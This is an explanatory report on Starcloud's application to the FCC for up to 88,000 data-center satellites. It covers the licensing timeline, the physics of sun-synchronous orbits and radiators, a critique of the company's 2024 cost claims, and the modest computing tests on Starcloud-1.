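# Starcloud's application to the FCC for 88,000 data-center satellites

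## Starcloud, the FCC and the main dates

An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry server-class computer chips and sell or use their computing power. Solar panels supply electricity, radiators (panels that emit infrared light) shed waste heat, and laser or radio links carry computing jobs up and results down. In February 2026 Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites that use radio, for permission to launch and operate up to 88,000 of these satellites as a single constellation. By April it had launched one satellite. About 15,000 active satellites of all kinds were in low Earth orbit that month, according to *SWF Filing* (2026), comments on the application from the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space.

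Several companies want to put data centers in orbit because, they say, electricity is hard to get on Earth. A large AI data center can draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city. Before it can open, the local utility has to study the new load and often has to build lines, substations or power plants, which can take years. In its application, Starcloud (2026) argued that energy infrastructure in the West has not kept up with AI and that the gap will probably widen. Philip Johnston, the company's chief executive, said in The Journal of Space Commerce's *Space Infrastructure Startup Raises $170 Million in Series A Round*, "We are quickly running out of places to build new energy projects". Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services* (2026) reported that Cowboy Space, which wants 20,000 data-center satellites, also cited the difficulty of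 powering data centers on Earth. SpaceX has asked for up to a million data-center satellites.

All of these statements come from companies that were seeking licenses or capital. They explain the motive well enough. Starcloud's application combines the claim that orbit is the only way to keep scaling with the claim that it is also the most cost-effective way to supply computing this decade. The second claim needs its own evidence, because a shortage of grid connections on Earth does not make orbit cheap.

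### The company

Philip Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded Starcloud as Lumen Orbit in El Segundo, California, in January 2024. Johnston had worked at the consultancy McKinsey. Feilden, the chief technology officer, came from Airbus Defence and Space and signed the FCC application. Oltean, the chief engineer, had worked at SpaceX and in Microsoft's Azure cloud business. Within weeks the company moved to Redmond, where SpaceX and Amazon both employ satellite engineers and Microsoft has its headquarters. Lumen Orbit renamed itself Starcloud in early 2025 after a legal challenge from Lumen Technologies, a telecommunications company, so documents from 2024 use the old name.

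Starcloud is still small, with about 35 employees in 2026. Its one satellite, the 60-kilogram Starcloud-1, launched in November 2025 on a SpaceX rideshare (a rocket launch shared by many customers' satellites), according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*.

### The orbit and the work

Low Earth orbit means any orbit below about 2,000 km. Starcloud wants several narrow shells, each up to 50 km thick, between 600 and 850 km. The application's accompanying technical form, Starcloud's *Satellite Space Station Authorizations* (2026), lists orbital periods of 5,792 seconds (97 minutes) at the bottom of that range and 6,107 seconds (102 minutes) at the top. A satellite there circles the Earth 14 or 15 times a day, and in many low orbits it spends about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. A data center in such an orbit would need heavy batteries or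 would have to stop work every hour and a half.

Starcloud's answer is a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar orbit that follows the line between day and night. Keeping a satellite on that line all year takes some care. The plane of an ideal orbit keeps its direction in space while the Earth travels round the Sun, so a plane that faced the Sun in March would lie edge-on to it in June. The Earth's equatorial bulge supplies the correction. It pulls on the satellite and slowly swings the orbital plane round, at the rate

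dΩ/dt = −(3/2) · J₂ · (R/a)² · n · cos i

Here Ω is the direction of the plane, J₂ (about 0.00108) measures the bulge, R is the Earth's equatorial radius, a is the radius of the orbit, n is the satellite's angular speed and i is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator. To keep pace with the Sun, the plane has to turn eastward by 360 degrees a year, or 0.986 degrees a day. For that, cos i must be negative, so the inclination has to be a little over 90 degrees. Starcloud entered 97.79 degrees for 600 km and 98.82 degrees for 850 km, and the formula gives 0.986 degrees a day for both.

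A sun-synchronous satellite crosses the equator at the same local time on every orbit. Starcloud chose 06:00, with the return crossing near 18:00. The American Astronomical Society (2026), the professional body of US astronomers, calls this the "terminator orbit" and puts the share of time in sunlight above 99%. That is slightly too high as a yearly average. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, satellites in these orbits pass through the Earth's shadow for some weeks around one of the solstices. A calculation from Starcloud's altitudes and inclinations gives up to about 20 minutes of darkness per orbit at 600 km, in a season of roughly three months, and average sunlight over the year of about 96% at 600 km and 98% at 850 km. Starcloud's phrase "near-continuous power generation" is fair, but its satellites would still need some battery power, or would have to slow their computing, for part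 of the year.

Starcloud asked for authority to do both AI training and inference. Training builds a model from data. Many chips adjust the model's internal numbers together over days or months, constantly exchanging results. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. One request seldom needs more than a few chips, so an operator can spread inference over machines that have little contact with one another. Training across many satellites would put far more load on the links between them. Starcloud's application describes the full constellation as providing "large-scale AI inference" for billions of users.

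### Why a data center needs a radio license

The Communications Act, the US law that set up the FCC, forbids anyone to operate a radio transmitter without a license, and the agency applies this to the satellites of US companies. Practically every satellite has a radio, if only to receive commands and report its condition. A US company therefore cannot operate one lawfully without going through the FCC's Space Bureau. (Federal agencies' own satellites go through a different office, and a commercial rocket launch needs separate permission from the Federal Aviation Administration.)

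The 88,000 satellites that Starcloud has asked the FCC to approve would hardly use radio. The company plans to send its ordinary traffic over laser links to other companies' satellites, which would relay it to the ground. The FCC does not license lasers. Starcloud is asking it for radio spectrum in the Ka-band, at roughly 18 to 30 GHz, as a backup channel for control signals.

The FCC reviews more than interference. Applicants must explain how they will avoid leaving debris in orbit, and the agency must find that granting the application serves the public interest. But the Secure World Foundation doubted that this is enough for constellations this large. It listed effects on airspace, the atmosphere and astronomy that may lie outside the FCC's authority and expertise, and noted that the international process for coordinating spectrum only partly covers systems built on optical links. It also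 pointed to Executive Order 14335, which directs the Department of Commerce to design an authorization process for space activities that existing rules do not clearly cover.

### From filing to decision

An application to the FCC goes through four steps. First, the company files it with a narrative, technical data and any requests for waivers (permission not to follow a particular rule). When Starcloud filed, the FCC's long-standing part 25 rules were in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Can FCC Regulation Keep Up With Space Race 2.0?* (2026) describes these rules.

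Next the Space Bureau decides whether to accept the application for filing. SatNews' *FCC Opens Review for SpaceX's 15,000-Satellite VLEO Constellation* (2025) explained in an earlier case that acceptance means the application meets the baseline technical requirements and the formal review can begin. It does not mean approval. The FCC's weekly notice, *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), uses standard wording which states that staff have found the applications acceptable "upon initial review" and that the agency may still return any that break its rules. An application may also have to wait for a decision on one ahead of it in the queue.

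Acceptance opens the period for public comment. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), released on 4 February, set the timetable for SpaceX's million satellites. Comments and petitions to deny were due by 6 March, responses by 16 March, and final replies by 23 March. A separate notice on ground stations, also titled *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), cites the statute that bars final action until 30 days after the notice.

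The decision can take much longer, and it may cover only part of the request. The FCC's *Actions Taken* (2026) records that Logos Space Services applied on 30 October 2024. Fifteen months later, on 30 January 2026, the Space Bureau granted part of the request and deferred the rest.

While Starcloud's application was pending, the FCC adopted a new part 100 on 22 July 2026 to replace part 25 of its rules, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). The FCC's announcement lists surety bonds, license terms and processing rounds among the rules it rewrote. A surety bond is money that a licensee forfeits if it fails to get its satellites into orbit on time. In a processing round, the FCC considers all applicants for the same radio band together. Starcloud had asked for waivers of the rules on surety bonds and processing rounds. An FCC statement on the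 vote calls for rules that let companies operate "hundreds of thousands of satellites", mentions data centers and promises a licensing "assembly line".

### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Johnston, Feilden and Oltean found Lumen Orbit |
| September 2024 | The company publishes its white paper on AI computing in orbit |
| Early 2025 | Lumen Orbit becomes Starcloud |
| November 2025 | Starcloud-1 reaches orbit |
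| 30 January 2026 | SpaceX applies for up to one million data-center satellites |
| 4 February 2026 | Starcloud applies for up to 88,000 |
| 13 March 2026 | The FCC accepts Starcloud's application for filing |
| 30 March 2026 | Starcloud announces a $170 million funding round |
| 10 and 13 April 2026 | The Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society comment |
| 22 July 2026 | The FCC adopts part 100 |
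| 21 August 2026 | Starcloud announces a further $250 million |
| 25 November 2026 | The FCC approves SpaceX's system |

Starcloud applied to the FCC in early February 2026. Feilden signed the narrative on 4 February, which the American Astronomical Society cites as the filing date, and the technology press was reporting the 88,000 satellites on 5 February. Some accounts wrongly date the request to April 2026, and may have mistaken the comments for the application.

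Some sources give slightly earlier dates, 2 or 3 February. The first probably comes from the file number, SAT-LOA-20260202-00073, which is a poor guide to the filing date. A file from the satellite operator Telesat from the same week also has "20260202" in its number, but the FCC lists it as filed on 4 February. Cowboy Space's file number contains 23 March, but the FCC gives the filing date as 11 May, seven weeks later. The system most likely assigns the number when an applicant opens a draft. Starcloud's technical form still has the word "DRAFT" in front of it.

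The FCC accepted the application on 13 March, as Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) and other trade outlets reported within days. Thirty days later was Sunday 12 April. FCC deadlines that fall on a weekend move to the next working day, which explains why the astronomers gave the date as 13 April.

SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) indicates that the FCC approved SpaceX's application in just under ten months. Starcloud applied five days after SpaceX and had no known decision by early December 2026.

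### What "Nvidia-backed" meant

News reports often describe Starcloud as backed by Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI computing. CNBC called it "Nvidia-backed" in a December 2025 headline. At the time, Starcloud was a member of Nvidia Inception, a free program that offers startups technical help and discounts and takes no shares in them. Starcloud had joined in 2024, and it had just flown an Nvidia H100, a data-center processor, on its first satellite. Accounts of its early funding list the venture firm NFX, In-Q-Tel (which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies) and several other investors, but not Nvidia.

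In March 2026 Advanced Television wrote, probably mistakenly, that Starcloud "counts Nvidia as an investor". Starcloud's press release on the August round, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation* (2026), lists Nvidia among the new investors, separately from existing ones such as Benchmark and EQT. Axios (2026) also distinguished Nvidia from the "insiders" in the deal. If Nvidia had invested earlier, Starcloud, as a young company, would have had good reason to say so.

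The phrase is literally true from August 2026. Nvidia invested $25 million, according to a source that TNW's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* cites via TechCrunch. That is a tenth of the round and would buy about 1.1% of the company at a $2.3 billion valuation. Nvidia is also developing a computing module for space with Starcloud and stands to sell it the chips, so its investment is weak evidence that orbital data centers will be profitable for anyone else.

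## 2024: the case for putting AI computing in orbit

Starcloud's founders began with an older idea, space-based solar power, in which satellites collect sunlight and beam the energy to the ground. Johnston said in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that most of that energy is lost on the way down and that much of the rest would go to data centers anyway. It seemed simpler to put the computers in orbit and use the power there.

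In September 2024, while the company was still called Lumen Orbit, its three founders made this case in a white paper, *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024). The paper proposed a single structure with 5,000 megawatts (MW) of computing power. By the founders' count, the largest data centers on Earth then reached about 100 MW. Containers full of chips would dock along a central spine, all within a few hundred meters of one another so that they could train a model together. Solar panels and radiators would form a sheet around them, about 4 km on each side. Lasers would link the structure to other satellites, and small "data shuttles" could carry up training data too bulky to transmit. In 2026, Starcloud instead applied for 88,000 separate satellites.

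The argument for it had four premises: steady sunlight, cooling without water, freedom from land and grid permits, and cheap launch.

Feilden and colleagues reasoned that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit works at full strength more than 95% of the time, with no night, clouds or air in the way. It would produce over five times as much energy as the same panel on the ground. They assumed that silicon solar cells cost $0.03 per watt and a launch costs $5 million, spread both costs over ten years, and calculated an energy cost of about $0.002 per kilowatt-hour. They gave the average US wholesale price as $0.045 per kilowatt-hour.

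Data centers on Earth use chillers to remove heat, and many evaporate large amounts of water. In orbit, radiators could emit the heat toward deep space, which has an effective temperature of about −270°C. The company expected to need no chillers or water there.

New energy projects in Western countries often take a decade or more to get through permits, rights of way and environmental reviews. The white paper's example was xAI, which ran gas generators at its Memphis data center because the grid was not ready. The founders saw satisfying regulators about collisions and debris as the one key hurdle in orbit. They also expected to avoid having to get radio spectrum by using lasers, which are unregulated, but this proved too optimistic.

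The rest of the case depends on cheap, frequent launches. The founders expected a new generation of reusable rockets to lift 100 tonnes for about $5 million, up to three times a day, so that one launcher could put up the whole 5 GW structure in two or three months. They converted the price to "approximately $30 per kilogram", but $5 million divided by 100 tonnes is $50 per kilogram. Both figures are far below the going rate in May 2026, which Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) put at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. At that time SpaceX had not yet reused the upper stage of Starship, the only rocket that Forethought considered on track to reach such low prices.

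### The 40 MW comparison

The white paper's best-known page is a table that compares running a 40 MW cluster for ten years on land and in space.

| Cost over ten years | On land | In space |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $140 million, at $0.04 per kWh | $2 million, for the solar array |
| Launch | None | $5 million, for one launch |
| Cooling | $7 million, for running chillers | No figure |
| Water | 1.7 million tons, with no price | None |
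| Building or satellite body | About equal | About equal |
| Backup power | $20 million | None |
| Radiation shielding | None | $1.2 million |
| All other hardware | About equal | About equal |
| Total of the priced items | $167 million | $8.2 million |

The land-side arithmetic is right, since 40,000 kilowatts for 87,600 hours at $0.04 per kilowatt-hour comes to $140 million. But the twentyfold gap in the last row covers only the cost of power and its accessories. The table leaves out the chips, which cost far more than either total, because both sides need them. At the $25.6 billion per gigawatt that Forethought used for computing hardware, 40 MW would cost about $1 billion. If every figure in the table were correct, going to orbit would save about 13% of the total cost with hardware included.

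Several of the white paper's figures for space are much too low. The founders counted one launch for the computing module, solar panels and radiators together, but elsewhere in the paper they expected the panels and radiators to need about as many launches as the computers. Weight is the larger problem. A 100-tonne launch for 40 MW allows 2.5 kg per kilowatt. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, added up the solar panels, batteries, radiators, structure, propulsion and other parts, and got 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. For 40 MW that is 1,360 to 2,360 tonnes, or 14 to 24 launches. Those launches would cost $68 million to $118 million at the white paper's hoped-for price, and $2 billion or more at the price of May 2026.

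The $2 million estimate for the solar array is also doubtful. It is based on the price of bare cells made for use on the ground and leaves out the frame, wiring and unfolding mechanism that a space array needs. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) gives very rough estimates of what space solar technology might cost in future, the lowest of which is $5 per watt. At that price, a 40 MW array would cost $200 million, more than the total in the land column.

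The table also has no line for building the radiators, assembling the structure in orbit, linking it to the ground, avoiding collisions or disposing of the structure at the end of its life. It has no line for replacing chips either, although few operators would keep the same processors for ten years and each replacement would need another launch. It treats a satellite's body and a building as about equal in cost, without explanation.

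The land column also omits the cost of land, a grid connection and years of waiting, even though delay was one of the founders' main reasons for putting data centers in orbit. Including the missing items would raise both totals. Forethought priced most of them and found that the totals would be roughly equal if launch prices fell to about $100 per kilogram.

### Sunlight in orbit and on the ground

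The premise about sunlight is the best supported. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square metre. Air absorbs and scatters some of it, so about 1,000 watts reach the ground at midday under a clear sky. A panel that converts 22% of sunlight to electricity, the white paper's figure, therefore produces about 300 watts per square metre in orbit and 220 on the ground in those conditions.

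The larger difference comes from how many hours a panel generates power. Engineers measure this with the capacity factor, a panel's actual yearly output divided by what it would produce if it always ran at its peak. The white paper gives a median of 24% for large US solar farms. A panel that always faces the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km has a capacity factor of about 96%, because it is in sunlight for about that share of the year.

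| Location | Peak output per m² | Capacity factor | Yearly output per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn-dusk orbit, 600 km | 299 W | 96% | 2,520 kWh |
| Median US solar farm | 220 W | 24% | 460 kWh |
| Northern Europe | 220 W | 10% | 190 kWh |

A panel in orbit produces about 5.4 times as much electricity as one at a typical US solar farm, close to the founders' figure. The advantage over a good site on the ground is smaller, and Forethought put it at three to five times. A solar-powered data center on the ground with no grid connection would also need large batteries or gas generators for the night, which favors orbit.

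The founders overstated their case when they wrote that the orbit has no day/night cycle and that a data center there needs no backup power. Starcloud's orbits have an eclipse season, and *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (2026) finds one in all the other announced sun-synchronous shells below 1,400 km.

A satellite that uses 200 kW needs 67 kWh of stored energy to run through a 20-minute eclipse. Batteries cannot safely be fully discharged thousands of times, and they lose capacity with age. Given Turyshev's ranges for these effects, the satellite would need between 350 kg and about 2 tonnes of batteries to keep working at full power. It could also carry fewer batteries and slow its chips down during eclipses. Either choice has drawbacks, but neither comes close to cancelling a fivefold advantage.

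At 300 watts per square metre, the same 200 kW satellite would need about 667 square metres of solar panels, more than the area of two tennis courts. A real array would be larger because cells age and do not fill the whole surface, and because wiring, pumps and lasers also use power. With Turyshev's allowances for these factors, the array needs about 1,130 square metres for every 200 kW that reaches the chips. The white paper's estimate of array size was also optimistic. With its stated cell efficiency and spacing, its 4 km by 4 km array would produce about 4.3 GW, and the sides would have to be 4.3 km long to reach 5 GW.

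### How a satellite gets rid of heat

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. On Earth, fans blow the heat into the air, or water carries it to a cooling tower. The vacuum of space has no air to carry heat away. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the space construction company Rendezvous Robotics, said in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) that the usual idea of space as a cold place is misleading. In an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), the former NASA official Rebekah Reed stressed that a satellite has to get rid of all the heat its computers make. It does so by pumping warm liquid through large panels, which radiate the heat as infrared light.

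The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that such a panel emits:

P = ε · σ · A · T⁴

P is the emitted power in watts. A is the area of the emitting surface in square metres, including both faces of a flat panel if both emit. T is the temperature of the surface in kelvins, which are degrees above absolute zero (0°C is 273 K). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the surface's emission as a fraction of a perfect emitter's. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

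A radiator panel at 300 K (27°C) with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴, or about 413 watts per square metre, from each face, and about 827 from both. To shed 200 kW, it needs an area of 200,000 ÷ 827, or about 242 square metres. Emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a hotter panel can be much smaller. At 333 K (60°C), the two faces emit 1,255 watts per square metre, and the panel needs about 159 square metres.

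These areas are too small, because the radiator also absorbs heat. If it lies in line with the solar panels, as in the white paper, one face is in full sunlight. Both faces also receive infrared radiation from the Earth, because a sheet that faces the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit is edge-on to the Earth. A coating can reflect most of the sunlight but not the Earth's infrared, because a surface that emits well at those wavelengths also absorbs well at them.

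In a later revision of the white paper, issued under the Starcloud name, Feilden and colleagues did this calculation for a radiator at 20°C. They found that it emits 770 watts per square metre from its two faces and absorbs 123 from the Sun and 14 from the Earth, for a net loss of 633. The figure for the Earth is too low, because they multiplied the planet's infrared by 0.09, the share of sunlight that the coating absorbs, instead of a value close to the coating's infrared emissivity of 0.92. They also counted only one face. With both corrections, the radiator absorbs about 126 watts per square metre from the Earth, and the net loss falls to about 520, or 18% less than they gave.

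The table below applies the corrected method to the 200 kW satellite, using the white paper's values for the coating and for the Earth's temperature and brightness.

| Radiator temperature | Emitted by both faces, per m² | Area with no absorbed heat | Area with sunlight and the Earth's heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 827 W | 242 m² | 344 m² |
| 333 K (60°C) | 1,255 W | 159 m² | 198 m² |

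Even the largest of these areas is about half the size of the 667-square-metre solar array. A hotter radiator emits more heat but absorbs the same amount from the Sun and the Earth, so the absorbed heat matters less.

### The objection that cooling is impossible

Many critics say that nobody can cool a data center in space. *Datacenters in space are a terrible, horrible, no good idea*, an essay by a former NASA engineer with a doctorate in space electronics, estimates the radiator area needed for the same 200 kW. It scales up a radiator system on the International Space Station, which sheds 16 kW from a panel of 42.5 square metres, and gets 531 square metres. That is a reasonable figure for older equipment, and about one and a half times the 344 square metres above.

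The author describes the radiator as 2.6 times the size of the accompanying solar array. But in the same essay, the author also gives the area of the station's array, which produces a little over 200 kW at peak, as about 2,500 square metres, and the radiator would be about a fifth of that area.

SpaceWar's *The Shadow Side* (2026), an attack on SpaceX's plans, goes further and calls radiators "physically inadequate" for AI chips. It compares the heat leaving a square centimetre of an Nvidia H100 chip (86 watts) with the heat leaving a square centimetre of radiator, and puts the gap at a factor of 11,000. The article's own numbers give a factor of about 1,100. Either gap matters little, because the radiator can be larger than the chip, and coolant spreads the heat over that larger surface, as it does in cooling systems on Earth. An ideal radiator for a rack of 72 Nvidia processors, which uses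 120 kW, would be large but not impossible, at 154 square metres by SpaceWar's own calculation.

SpaceWar makes a better point, that working radiators shed less heat than ideal ones. It reports that the space station sheds 70 kW from 422 square metres, or 166 watts per square metre. At that rate the 200 kW satellite would need about 1,200 square metres of radiator, nearly twice the area of its solar array. A designer could still build one that large, but it would be heavy.

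The first real difficulty is the radiators' mass. Forethought estimated that radiators from the space station's era shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding 200 kW would take more than 15 tonnes of them. It thought 170 to 360 watts per kilogram was possible with carbon-fiber panels and better coatings, which would cut the mass to between 0.6 and 1.2 tonnes. No one had flown radiators that light at the size a data center needs.

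*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) more cautiously estimates that 1 MW of computing needs 2,500 square metres of radiator with a mass of 12.5 tonnes, or 2.5 tonnes for 200 kW. The area is large because the calculation counts only one face of the radiator as emitting heat and adds a quarter to the heat load for pumps and other equipment.

A hotter radiator would be smaller and lighter, but heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chips have to be hotter still. Turyshev pointed out that a panel at 350 K is already at 77°C, before adding the temperature differences from the chip to its cold plate, through the coolant and into the panel. Gaalema and colleagues estimated that with liquid cooling and a radiator at 60°C, a modern processor reaches its limit of about 105°C. It then uses about a third more energy for each token (a word or piece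 of a word that a language model produces) than a chip at 41°C. Supplying that energy takes more solar panels, which offset some of the saved radiator area.

The satellite also has to pump water past the chips to carry away their heat. Moving 200 kW with water that warms by 10 degrees takes a flow of nearly 5 kg a second, kept up for years without a repair. A smaller temperature rise keeps the chips cooler but needs a faster flow and a stronger pump. Failures develop quickly. In one example from *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, a 25 kg unit producing 5 kW loses its cooling and warms by 0.4 degrees a second, using up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. The satellite has to cut the power automatically because it may not be in contact with a controller in time.

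A larger radiator is also more likely to be punctured, because small meteoroids and debris strike at random. If one panel has a 90% chance of completing its mission without a puncture, ten such panels have only a 35% chance of all doing so. If they share a coolant loop, one hole could drain them all. Designers therefore divide the radiator into sections with their own valves and sensors, which add weight.

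Finally, the panels have to fold to fit inside a rocket and open without jamming. The station's radiators went up in pieces, and astronauts assembled them over 13 years. At the white paper's rate of 633 watts per square metre, a 40 MW cluster needs about 63,000 square metres of radiator, 150 times as much as the station has. In the paper's original version, Feilden and colleagues called the heat-rejection system "the most significant technical challenge" for very large data centers in space, but the revised version omits that phrase.

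### Tethers and integrated panels

Google's Project Suncatcher would avoid giant radiators by dividing the work among separate satellites with small ones. The company's paper on the project, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), proposes satellites that carry Google's own AI chips and cool them with heat pipes and radiators. A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, so it needs no pump.

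Two university groups have proposed designs that spread the chips across a single structure. At the University of Pennsylvania, Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, would hang thousands of small computers on a cable that points toward the Earth. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end, while the upper end tends to swing outward, so the cable stays taut without a rigid frame. Each computer has two round solar panels, 3 metres across, that together supply about 2 kW. Small pumps circulate water that carries the computer's heat to a radiator measuring 2 by 3 metres. The panels sit at a slight angle to each other so that the pressure of sunlight turns them back toward the Sun when they drift. A chain of 1,000 computers would have 2 MW of power and stretch for a few kilometres, and a chain of 10,000 would have 20 MW.

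A puncture in this design disables one of the thousands of computers. Debris could also cut the cable, so the team specified three parallel tethers. In a simulation of a 0.1-gram particle hitting the edge of a panel, the chain twisted by a fraction of a degree once the motion had spread along it. The team chose an altitude of about 1,600 km, roughly twice that of Starcloud's highest shell, to avoid all eclipses. Radiation is stronger there, but the team expects commercial chips to survive it for five years with occasional resets.

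The weak point is the radiator's weight. Bargatin and colleagues allow about 5 kg for 6 square metres, or 0.8 kg per square metre. Turyshev considers 2 to 10 kg per square metre realistic, including pipes, supports and puncture protection.

Gaalema and colleagues, at the University of Austin, would combine the solar array, chips and radiator in a single panel, a square 1.7 metres on a side and less than 7 mm thick. Solar cells cover the front. Behind them, across a thin insulating gap, a 1 kW set of chips sits on a vapor chamber, a flat version of a heat pipe that spreads the heat over the whole back of the panel, which serves as the radiator. Because the radiator is as large as the solar array, it can shed the heat from one face at only 35°C, with the chips at about 41°C. The design has no pumps, and no long cables or pipes to carry power and heat across the structure. Sophia Space, a startup,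 is developing tiles that work on the same principle.

A satellite of about 16,000 of these panels would roll up inside a single Starship and open into a strip 20 metres wide and 2.2 km long. Its designers estimate its power at 16 MW and its mass at about 150 tonnes, or 9 kg per kilowatt. That is nearly four times the weight per kilowatt that the white paper's table allows, but a quarter of Turyshev's lowest estimate. Reaching that figure would require almost every component to be custom-made, including solar cells that combine silicon with perovskite, a newer light-absorbing material.

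The design also assumes constant sunlight at 1,000 km, but a dawn-dusk orbit at that altitude still passes through the Earth's shadow for part of each year. The weight budget includes no batteries for the computers, so, as designed, all 16 MW of computing would shut down on every pass through the shadow.

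## November 2025: the first satellite and what it showed

Starcloud launched its first satellite, Starcloud-1, on 2 November 2025, fourteen months after the white paper. It left Florida on a SpaceX Falcon 9 and separated from the rocket 74 minutes later, according to *STARCLOUD-1*, a page in the SatNOGS database, which is kept by volunteers who track satellites by radio. The 60 kg satellite is the size of a small refrigerator, and its main processor is an Nvidia H100 graphics processing unit (GPU). Starcloud says the chip is 100 times more powerful than any GPU previously in space.

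Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the satellite has five Nvidia GPUs and that the H100 "gets the press". He conceded in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that "calling it a data center is a stretch" and preferred to describe it as the first satellite with data-center-grade GPUs.

A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, according to *Orbital AI Computing* (2026). Starcloud's entire satellite, including the solar panels, batteries and radio, had to weigh less than half that. Its engineers removed the casing, the heat sinks and the parts that convert mains electricity from the H100 unit, which cut the unit's mass by 80%.

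### Power and running time

Starcloud-1 flies at about 500 km with an inclination of 45.4 degrees, according to Sonik's *STARCLOUD-1*, another tracking page. This is not the dawn-dusk orbit that the white paper relied on, and the satellite can spend up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow.

An H100 can draw about 700 watts. In MCJ's podcast *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026), recorded five weeks after launch, Johnston said that the satellite's peak draw is 1 kW and that it runs on batteries "a lot of the time". He did not give the solar panels' output, but he said that the next satellite, then planned at 10 kW, would generate 100 times as much power, which implies about 100 watts for Starcloud-1. He later put the next satellite at 8 kW, which would imply 80 watts.

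A steady 100 watts could run a 1 kW load 10% of the time. The panels are in sunlight for only about two-thirds of an average orbit, and the radio and flight computer also need power, so 5% is more likely. That is a little over an hour a day, whereas an H100 in a data center on the ground can run around the clock. The 5% estimate is rough because "100 times" is a round promotional figure and the chip could run for longer at reduced power.

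Heat also limits the running time. Starcloud submerged the motherboard, power system and GPUs in a phase-change material, which absorbs heat as it melts. The University of Illinois' *Researchers take heat sink experiments to space* describes a similar experiment with wax on a CubeSat, a miniature satellite built from 10 cm cubes. Melting a kilogram of paraffin wax takes about 200 kilojoules, so a 1 kW load melts a kilogram about every 200 seconds. Ten minutes of computing would melt 3 kg, and the wax would have to lose its heat and harden before the next session. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the company "can't run that continuously".

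### The three computing tests

Before launch, TBPN Digest's *Star Cloud founder defends space-based GPU compute* (2025) reported that the satellite would train a "miniaturized GPT model". In December 2025 Starcloud announced that it had done so with nanoGPT, a short teaching program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. GeekWire reported that the company trained the model on the complete works of Shakespeare and quoted a sample of the model's output: "They can it like you from me speak."

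GeekWire did not give the model's size or the training time. Karpathy's instructions for nanoGPT include a small Shakespeare example with about 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training it takes about three minutes on one A100, the chip that Nvidia sold before the H100. A student can train a nanoGPT model on a laptop, though Starcloud may have trained a larger version. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of H100 time to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, some 600 million times the chip time of Karpathy's example. The orbital test showed that the chip and its software could complete a training run.

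The company also ran Gemma, a family of small models that Google lets anyone download. Asked for a witty first statement, the model produced the "Greetings, Earthlings!" message that many news reports quoted. Johnston has repeatedly called the model "a version of Gemini", the name of Google's larger, closed models, and *SpaceMoE* (2026), a paper on running AI models across satellites, lists Gemma and a Gemini variant as if Starcloud had run both. Gemma is almost certainly the right name, because the message includes the words "I'm Gemma". Starcloud's web page calls the model Gemini but also quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, congratulating the company on using Gemma.

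Running Gemma is ordinary inference, and many versions of the model fit on a single desktop graphics card. A data center would use an H100 to serve many users at once, all day. Starcloud has shown that its chip can answer a question but has not reported how many requests it handled or how fast. Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026) reported in October that Google had also run a Gemma model, Gemma 4, on a satellite with four of its own AI chips and used it to write a haiku.

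The third test came closest to work a customer might pay for. Capella Space operates satellites with synthetic-aperture radar, which combines echoes received along the satellite's path into detailed images and works at night and through cloud. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that such a satellite may collect 5 gigabytes of data a second but send only about 1 gigabit a second to the ground, one-fortieth as much, and only while a ground station is in view. A computer in orbit could search the images for a ship and send down only its position.

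This test had not yet happened in December 2025, but by the following spring Johnston counted it among the satellite's achievements, according to SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*. He did not give the number of images, the processing time or the accuracy. The data probably did not come directly from Capella's satellites, since Johnston described laser terminals for receiving such data as equipment for Starcloud-2. If the images were sent to Earth and then up to Starcloud's satellite, the test showed that the chip could analyse them, but it did not save time or reduce transmission. Companies on the ground routinely do this kind of analysis on one or a few GPUs.

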